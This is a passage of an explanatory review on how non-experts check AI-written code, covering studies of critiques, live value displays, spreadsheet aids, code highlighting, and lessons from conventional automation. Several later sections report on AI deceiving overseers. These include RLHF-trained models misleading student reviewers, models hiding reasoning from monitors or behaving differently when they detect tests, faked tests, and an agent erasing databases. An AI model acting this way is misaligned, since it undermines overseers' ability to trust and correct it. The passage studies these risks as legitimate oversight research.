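A critic could also back up each complaint with an example, such as "For customers who spent 100 and 0, the script returns 100." The manager knows that the average should be 50. The tool could run the script to check each example and drop any complaint it couldn't support with one, such as a complaint about an invented bug. This would also lose some complaints about real bugs, since examples can be hard to find, but the non-expert could judge those that remained. McAleese and colleagues did not test critiques of this kind.

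### Watching values while the code runs

Live programming shows what code does with actual data. The editor displays the program's values beside each line and updates them whenever somebody changes the code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested it with 17 Python users. Eight had the live display, and nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

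Each person did two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, settling ties alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was right. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were right.

Everyone with the live display judged the suggestions accurately, though some ran out of time while repairing them. In the other group, three people accepted a letter-pair program that settled ties wrongly, and three ran out of time on the dog data before working out which suggestions to trust. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the last three cases as under-reliance, although running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting good code.

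Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. But five of the nine people without the display failed at least one task (one failed both), compared with none of the eight who had it. A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That calculation combines two kinds of failure after the results were known, so it is only suggestive.

One of the people who accepted a wrong program had relied on its comments. The opening comment said the program settled ties alphabetically, but it didn't. Five of the eight people with the live display noticed the problem because they could see two pairs with the same count. The display showed this only because the researchers had supplied a string that contained a tie. The display made no detectable difference to people's confidence.

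The display probably helped because it made checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. But as Sato points out, the participants could also read the code next to the values, so the result may not carry over to people who can't read code.

### Helper columns and summary rows

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents a spreadsheet tool that hides all the code and describes each calculation in plain language. Its helper columns show the intermediate steps of a calculation for every row. Its summary rows show one example of each way the program behaves on the data, with the number of other rows like it.

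In the researchers' example, an analyst wants a column of people's initials. The program's description, that it joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, is accurate and sounds right. But the result is blank for anyone without a middle name. The summary rows show this at once, with one example from the nine rows that worked and one from the two that didn't. *Co-audit* (2023), which covers tools for double-checking AI output, adds that people could use helper columns to repair a program by typing the value they expected.

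In the study, 24 spreadsheet users each checked four AI-written calculations, two correct and two with a bug that affected a few rows. They had descriptions and summary rows for every task and helper columns for half. Within the seven minutes allowed, they reached the right verdict in 43 of 48 checks of correct calculations but only 20 of 48 checks of faulty ones. In the other 28 checks of faulty calculations, they gave a wrong diagnosis in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The faulty calculations were also more complex, so a d′ computed from these figures would reflect task difficulty as well as people's ability to tell correct calculations from faulty ones.

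Helper columns did not detectably improve people's judgement. On one faulty task, 2 of the 12 people with helper columns reached the right verdict, compared with 7 of the 12 without them, though this difference could be due to chance. The bug was in the last of a chain of conditions, and people had to expand the columns four times to get to it. People with helper columns were also less confident on this task.

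Participants still rated the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values. They rated summary rows slightly higher, although some never worked out what the rows meant. One said after using them, "I still don't know what it means." A tool's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it helps people find faults. Ferdowsi and colleagues had no group without any aids, so the study can't show whether ColDeco is better than a plain spreadsheet. Three-quarters of the participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, so people who can't program might find ColDeco harder to use.

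### Finding the shop's missing customers

The table shows how different displays might present the shop's faulty average of 80, which should be 40.

| Display | What the manager would see | Could the manager tell that 80 is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of two buyers | 100 and 60, average 80 | No, because 80 is right for this sample |
| All four customers | 100, 60, 0 and 0, average 80 | Yes, by doing the sum |
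| Live values beside the code | 4 rows, then 2 rows, total 160, average 80 | Perhaps, if they realise that the rows are customers |
| A helper column | "Counted in the average?" Yes, yes, no, no | Yes, if they look down the column |
| Summary rows | A customer who spent 100, counted (1 more like this), and a customer who spent 0, not counted (1 more like this) | Yes, almost immediately |

The full list works well for four customers, but nobody would add up 4,000. Summary rows would still need only two lines. They would also draw attention to the customers who bought nothing, so the manager wouldn't have to think of them. People missed that step most often when they checked for silent defects.

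The last two rows of the table assume an extension of ColDeco, because the prototype handled only calculations that fill a column, not those that produce a single figure such as an average. Its method of grouping rows would still suit the shop. It tags each value by simple features, such as whether it is empty or positive, and groups rows whose tags match. A customer who spent nothing has no positive value, so they fall into a separate group.

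Faults that these tags don't capture would stay hidden. An invoice due on 29 February would probably have the same tags as an invoice due on any other day, so the accountant whose script mishandled that date would see one ordinary example from the group and have no reason to worry.

A display of the real data can be enough when a script will run only once. Some participants in the live-programming study relied more on values for the dog data because they thought the program had to work only on the table in front of them. If the manager has checked every kind of customer in this month's data, it doesn't matter how the script would treat other kinds, such as someone who has returned a coat, unless the manager uses it again next month and one appears.

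### Highlighting uncertain code

Instead of showing results, a tool can mark the parts of a program that deserve a closer look. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The tool can highlight low-probability tokens, though these are not necessarily mistakes. If ten names for a new variable are equally good, the model may give each of them a low probability. It can also give a high probability to a mistake.

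Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared these highlights with ones that marked the tokens a programmer would be likely to change. To identify those tokens, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of AI-written code and highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had edited. Thirty other programmers then had ten minutes to work on each of three faulty programs, one with each kind of highlight and one with none.

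| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People worked faster with highlights of likely edits than with highlights of low-probability tokens, and they added less code than they did with no highlights. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit on any measure, and one participant saw so many of these highlights that they became "noise".

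People followed the better highlights. Tokens marked by these highlights survived unchanged 35.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the same tokens without highlighting. For low-probability tokens the difference was small, at 73.9% with highlighting and 76.8% without. So people didn't simply edit whatever was highlighted, which suggests some discrimination. But every program in the study was faulty, so the results can't show whether highlights would also lead people to reject or damage correct code.

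In one program, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass all the tests, but a defect remained that made the program fail in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights left that defect in place, as did three of the ten with the other highlights and two of the eleven with none. These groups are too small to show that highlights made people overlook the defect, but the results do show that someone can follow a highlight to one fault and miss another.

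Even these programmers, half of whom had used Python for more than five years, said they didn't always know what to do about a highlight. One couldn't tell whether to delete the marked code or add to it. A shaded line of Python would only worry the shop manager. It would probably raise the manager's threshold for accepting scripts without improving d′, unless the highlight came with a description of the doubt in ordinary words.

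### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. For example, the tool can ask for their own answer before it shows the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did. People tended to like the designs less when they performed better with them. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Cau and Spano's study, explanations had increased overreliance in this same group.

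Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily make people better at telling correct code from incorrect code, and thinking harder helps only if they have something relevant to think about. A manager who can't read code will gain little from having to study a script for a minute before accepting it.

A partial explanation can give non-experts something to work out. The tool might show "160 divided by __" and prompt the manager to fill in the number of customers before revealing that the script used 2. The manager would write 4 and see the conflict. If the tool had shown the whole calculation, the manager might have missed the error. This works only if the tool leaves out the right number. Asking for the total instead would not reveal the error.

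Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 beginners who knew basic JavaScript 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university courses. A third had no AI, a third used it freely, and a third had to explain in their own words how the AI's code worked before they could add it to the app. A second AI model graded these explanations and, if one fell short, asked guiding questions and made the person try again.

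Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, put a fault into everyone's app, and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. The app appeared to enrol a student in a course, but the course vanished when the page reloaded.

| Group | Average score for the app | Repaired the fault later |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 18 of 26 |
| AI used freely | 92.4% | 6 of 26 |
| AI, with explanations required | 89.1% | 16 of 26 |

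Having to explain the code took people a median of about 14 minutes, but they still finished well before the group without AI. The difference between 6 and 16 repairs is too large to put down to chance. Among people who used the AI freely, the six who succeeded asked it for explanations about ten times as often as those who failed. They may have learned from the answers, or they may have been more capable students to begin with.

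The requirement to explain may not fully account for the result. The standard question was about how the code handled updates to the app's data, and Sankaranarayanan later inserted the fault in that same part. People who had answered the question several times had good reason to look there first. They had also received some tutoring from the grader and spent about 16 minutes longer on the app than the people who used AI freely. A fault in a part of the app that the question didn't cover would have been a fairer test.

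The experiment also measured repair rather than acceptance. The participants all knew that the app was broken, so the results can't show whether explaining code helps people notice a fault. It plausibly would, at least for people who can read some code.

The same requirement would be a poor fit for the shop manager. In the experiment, 62% of the rejected explanations repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining what caused what. A manager who can't read the script could do little more than that, and would probably paste in the tool's own explanation. A better test would be to ask the manager what the average should be for two customers, one who spent 100 and one who spent nothing, and then run the script on them.

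### Someone has to know the right answer

In all of these studies, someone had worked out the right answer beforehand, or at least where the problem was. Contractors planted the bugs used to train CriticGPT. Six programmers repaired the code before Vasconcelos and colleagues could highlight the likely edits. A tool working on new code has no such repairs, although its maker could try to predict edits from records of how programmers changed similar code.

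In *ELABORATION*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much this knowledge can help. They had an AI model act as a reviewer and give feedback to four other models on programming problems that appeared after those models were trained. A "student" reviewer had only its own knowledge, while a "teacher" also had correct solutions and notes on each problem. Averaged over the four models, the student's feedback raised the share of problems solved by about 3 percentage points and the teacher's by about 10. Some of the teacher's advantage may have come from passing on parts of the solution. Yang and colleagues did not simulate novice reviewers because they expected novices to give little useful feedback.

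That is too pessimistic about people who know the subject. The manager can't write a correct script but can work out the correct answer for two customers and leave the script to the tool. Sato calls a condition checkable if anybody could tell whether an output meets it without asking the user to judge anything further. "The average must count every customer on the list" is checkable, while "the number looks wrong" is not. In the accounts Sato compared, AI tools applied checkable conditions in their next attempt. In one case, though, a later version failed a condition that an earlier one had met, so the manager should repeat the two-customer test whenever the script changes.

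The manager can't work out some answers by hand. If the tool forecasts next month's sales, every intermediate value may look reasonable, and a critic's objections may be as hard to judge as the forecast. The manager could ask the tool to forecast last month's sales using only earlier data, then compare the result with actual sales. But a bad method can get one month right by luck, and deciding how many months are enough takes some knowledge of statistics.

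## How supervising AI differs from supervising conventional automation

A shop manager who can't tell whether a sales forecast is sound has a problem that plant operators had long before coding tools existed. Conventional automation means engineered systems with a fixed, specified function, such as autopilots, alarms and process controllers. Companies install it largely because it does a job better than people can, and then ask people to supervise it. Much of what researchers learned from those supervisors applies to AI-written code, but several differences affect how much explanations can help a supervisor.

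### What carries over from older automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the human's part harder. Operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill to run it by hand, yet they have to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, which later operators would not have.

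Professional programmers who have stopped reading code may be in the same position. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Non-experts have no programming skill to lose, but they can lose other knowledge. A manager who used to work out the monthly average by hand would remember that some customers buy nothing, but might forget this after two years of leaving the calculation to a tool.

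As with conventional automation, people monitor AI less closely after it has worked well. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, and that operators monitor badly once a system has worked well for a long time. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company that requires a signature on every AI-written script may likewise find that people sign without noticing what the script contains. False alarms also have the same effect in both cases, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the alarm checks.

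Operators sometimes rejected automation as well. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields where technology plays a critical role and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because people rarely get to practise dealing with its failures.

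### Overseers who know less than the system

Pilots and plant operators train for years, and some industries check what they know. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulations require nuclear operators' knowledge to be certified, but that such rules cover engineered systems with well-understood principles. Nobody certifies the sales staff who approve AI-written scripts. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose to interview experienced developers, and expect oversight to be harder for people with a less accurate picture of how agents work.

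The contrast with older automation is less sharp than it seems. Many of the best-known experiments on automation, including Skitka's study of automation bias, used students. Bainbridge also asked whether an unskilled person could monitor a plant, and answered that anyone doing so must know how the process should behave, which takes special training or displays.

Skill does not fully solve the problem either. A computer can weigh more factors than an operator can, and faster, so the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear which decision to accept when the operator and the computer disagree.

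But plant operators knew what rising pressure meant, even if they couldn't follow the controller's calculations. The shop manager understands the shop but not the script. This strengthens the third prediction, that evidence will help non-experts only if it uses knowledge they already have. Bainbridge suggested displays that show operators the target values for the process. For the manager, one such value is the number of customers who should be included in the average.

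### Code and explanation from the same source

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can look at an altimeter, which has its own sensor. A coding tool usually writes both the code and the explanation, so a single misreading of the request can affect both.

Suppose 10% of scripts are faulty, and the manager compares each script's result with either a separate check or the tool's own explanation. Both always match when the script is correct, but the separate check also matches 10% of faulty scripts, while the explanation matches 90% of them. A match with the separate check lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 1.1%, whereas a match with the explanation lowers it only to 9.1%. The manager sees agreement in both cases, and may find it equally reassuring.

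Older automation sometimes lacked independent displays. By 1983, some plants showed operators computer-generated values, and Bainbridge asked how operators would notice if the computer was wrong. One proposal was to wire the most important displays directly to the plant and use software only for the details. Automatic control could also hide a fault by compensating for it until it was too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, which code with a silent defect does not do.

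Unlike a faulty gauge, an AI that writes faulty code can also give reasons for accepting it that are tailored to the user's question. This strengthens the first prediction, that giving people reasons to accept the code will make them more likely to accept it, whether it is correct or faulty.

Displayed reasoning could be a partly separate source of clues, but that source may be getting worse. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill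 and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises findings that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving particular things out of it when told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful. What a model does write can also be unsound. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated a security incident, found that the model often gave invalid justifications for what it did.

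This research mostly concerns agents that do things they shouldn't, not ordinary bugs. But it also matters to the shop manager, because a line of reasoning such as "remove the empty rows first" can be a clue only if the model writes it down.

For code, the result of running the program is the closest thing to a directly wired gauge. The table of four customers is independent evidence if ordinary software fills it in by running the script. But if the language model writes the table as part of its answer, the table is just more explanation, and the model may make up a figure that fits, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in the study of IntelliExplain.

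### Training on what people approve

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. If people approve of convincing mistakes, RLHF can reward those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in code. They first observed that student programmers typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. They then rewarded a small coding model for passing tests, using only the two simplest for each problem, which were those its programs had passed most often before this training. This reward imitated the students' judgements well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student's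 judgements and another's, and 0.49 between the students' judgements and the program's actual correctness.

Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
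| Faulty programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

They had become worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, not just readier to accept programs. Approving a correct program lowers the error rate, and approving a faulty one raises it. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs had stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to faulty programs.

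After training, the model's faulty programs were harder for students to catch with their usual checks. Before training, these programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all of a student's tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so students depended more on testing. In one example, the later program passed every test the student tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

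These programs came without explanations, but Wen and colleagues ran a second task with them. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, with the AI's argument for it. After the AI was trained with one reward, they accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With another reward, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. The later arguments were more consistent, so people had fewer contradictions to help them notice wrong answers.

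There are good reasons not to apply these figures to today's coding tools. The models were small and are now old. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the later programs, but the increase only just reached statistical significance. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests also encourages it to write programs that pass only easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing all of a problem's tests, it wrote more correct programs and misled people far less, so the quality of the reward seems to matter more than the use of rewards.

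A more serious doubt is that much of the evidence may be due to major bugs in the original code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reached this conclusion in a later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which found that the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates a real incentive to mislead people, but the size of its effect under normal training remains uncertain.

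The models that judge answers in place of people during training are also flawed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the preferences of such models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. Training could therefore encourage vague or technical explanations that people don't like. The shop manager would find little to check in a vague explanation and would be unable to check a technical one.

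Conventional automation offers little precedent for a system that gradually changes its behavior to match what its users approve of. Manufacturers adjusted displays and warnings to please customers, but an autopilot didn't gradually change how it flew based on what pilots liked.

If training makes faulty work more convincing, acceptance would rise more for faulty code than for correct code. d′ would then fall, contrary to the part of the first prediction that said persuasive text would leave it about the same. Training could also weaken the second prediction, that checkable evidence improves discrimination, if everyone relies on the same check. Suppose every shop tested its averages on one customer who spent 100 and one who spent nothing, and toolmakers rewarded their models for passing that test. The models would learn to handle that case but might still mishandle refunds.

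### Capability that varies by task and version

Conventional automation was also uneven in capability. Lee and See developed the notions of resolution and specificity for it, and Bainbridge noted that a plant might automate normal running but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. But the operators knew what the automation was meant to handle, because engineers had decided it.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who observe that the designers of such AI systems do not write the behaviour into program code, and that nobody can yet read it from the code. Even the maker of a coding tool has to test it to find out, for example, whether it is good at totals and bad at dates. The maker may then replace the model with a new version that behaves differently, while the chat window stays the same. An airline retrains its pilots when it moves them to a different type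 of aircraft, but most people who use coding tools get no such training.

Experience is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the tool is. Suppose the shop manager asks for three scripts involving dates before the next version arrives. If the tool gets 95% of such scripts right, there is an 86% chance that all three will be correct, and if it gets only 80% right, the chance is still 51%.

Published track records have the same weakness. A figure such as "188 of the last 200 averages were right" might describe a version that nobody uses any more. Evidence about the script in front of the manager doesn't depend on what the tool did last month, so changes in the tool's capability strengthen the case for relying on such evidence rather than on the tool's reputation.

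### A finished product, with little feedback

Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which helped them interpret what happened next. By contrast, the shop manager gets a finished script without having followed how the tool wrote it, and may never learn of any errors in it.

People in jobs that don't involve AI also judge finished products without feedback. Factory inspectors judge finished goods, and airport security staff seldom learn about the items they missed. But operators of conventional automation more often saw the results of their decisions, because a badly controlled plant eventually produces bad output or trips an alarm. Bainbridge thought that operators develop the knowledge they need only by using it and getting feedback about how well it works.

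Lack of feedback strengthens the first prediction, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust if they never find out which ones were wrong. It also strengthens the fourth, that explanations raise confidence even when judgement has not improved, because people don't lose confidence over faults they never discover.

A company could give staff the feedback they lack by planting faults in scripts and telling them afterwards which ones they had missed. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staff would therefore need to know that the company had planted the faults, or they might blame the tool and start rejecting good scripts.

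A shop manager checking a finished AI-written script has one large advantage over a plant operator, because the check can wait. Some failures in a nuclear reactor develop within seconds, and Bainbridge argued that only an automatic response is fast enough for them. The manager also does not have to watch a dial for hours, so the research on fading attention applies less directly to them than to plant operators.

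Coding agents reduce this advantage because they take actions while writing the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit agent that erased databases, and point out that users have to assess an agent's actions as well as its outputs. An explanation of the finished code comes too late to prevent damage the agent has already done.

### More output than people can review

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI could produce more output than humans can oversee long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers left fewer comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. A falling comment rate is what one would expect if reviewers were running out of time, but it doesn't prove that they review less carefully, since good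 code needs fewer comments.

Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic predicts human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced.

Bainbridge wrote that operators of a plant with many control loops could not find the right part quickly without alarms, but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. Someone also has to notice when the alarm system fails. Similarly, when an AI critic reviews AI-written code, someone has to notice when the critic fails, and a critic built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same errors.

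Better tools may not cancel out the extra volume, as the invented figures below illustrate. In this example, the tool produces five times as many scripts but makes faults only a fifth as often. The overseer has time to check ten scripts a week, chosen at random, and each check finds 60% of faults.

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts per week | 20 | 100 |
| Share that are faulty | 10% | 2% |
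| Faulty scripts per week | 2 | 2 |
| Faults the overseer catches, on average | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Faults that get through, on average | 1.4 | 1.88 |

The number of faults stays the same, but the overseer catches only a fifth as many, about one every two months instead of more than one a fortnight, so each check feels less worthwhile. The overseer would do better to check the scripts where a fault would cause the most harm. A non-expert who knows the business can often identify these.

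The volume of code may matter less to the typical non-expert than to a professional. The shop manager might need only two scripts a week, and more time to review them would not help unless there were something to check besides the code.

As volume grows, people will more often skip evidence that takes effort to use. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. This weakens the second prediction in practice. A display that would improve people's judgement if they studied it for five minutes won't help if they have only 20 seconds, because they may take in only a fluent explanation.

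### Trust in purpose when a system may recognise a test

People who supervised an autopilot could usually take its purpose for granted, because its designers built it to fly the aircraft and it could not behave differently when unobserved. Purpose is one of the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe, and it is harder to take for granted if a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of how the system behaves in use.

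According to 凤凰网's summary of AISI's December report, models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, and in one test before release, a model considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated.

An AI model can notice that it is being tested without acting differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. But cheema argues that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

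Conventional automation has misled testers too. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. People had written this deception into the software, where investigators could find it. An AI model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

For an ordinary script, this difference probably matters less than the others. It hardly affects whether a sentence about averages persuades the manager. It matters more for track records, because a toolmaker's figures usually come from tests and might be better than the tool's everyday performance.

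It also matters much less for the script than for the model that wrote it. A finished script will treat two made-up customers the same as real ones unless it contains a special case for them. That can happen, since Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete programs and faked tests among the problems that careless reviewers may miss. The manager can guard against this by choosing the test customers after the tool has written the script and not telling the tool about them before the test.

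### Code can be run, tested and sometimes proved correct

Engineers can't cause a reactor meltdown to test whether its operators would cope. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, and that engineers may not know how a plant would behave in a fault they can predict but have never experienced. By contrast, anyone can copy a script and run the copy on thousands of invented cases without harming the shop that uses it.

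Usually somebody has to know the right answer to each case, but a general rule can sometimes replace those answers. For the shop's script, the average multiplied by the number of customers on the list must equal total spending. The script's average of 80, multiplied by 4 customers, gives 320, but the customers spent only 160. The manager can follow this rule without knowing any programming, and a computer can apply it to as many invented lists as the manager likes. If a fault affects 1% of such lists, a test of 300 random lists would miss it about 5% of the time.

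This strengthens the second prediction for code in particular. Checkable evidence is easy to produce, and it comes from the program's behaviour rather than the tool's description of it. Few of the processes that people traditionally supervised produced so much evidence at so little risk.

A mathematical proof goes further because it can cover every possible input. Proof-checking software can confirm each step, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The software can also check proofs much faster than people can read code, so volume is less of a problem.

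But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. If the specification says to average over only the customers who bought something, the shop's faulty script could be proved to meet it. Somebody still has to judge whether the specification matches what the manager wants, and even the programmers who judged AI-written assertions did badly at this kind of task. The manager would probably see only a plain-language translation of the specification, which is itself an explanation and may leave out the detail that matters.

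Judging a specification is at least a smaller job than judging a whole program, and the manager can draw on what they know, such as which customers to count.

Engineers also test conventional control software, and sometimes prove parts of it correct. But the operator supervises a physical plant, where pipes corrode and sensors drift in ways that no proof about the software covers. Proofs about some AI-written code have the same limit. Engineers could prove that a forecasting script carries out its method correctly, but not that next month's customers will behave as the method assumes.
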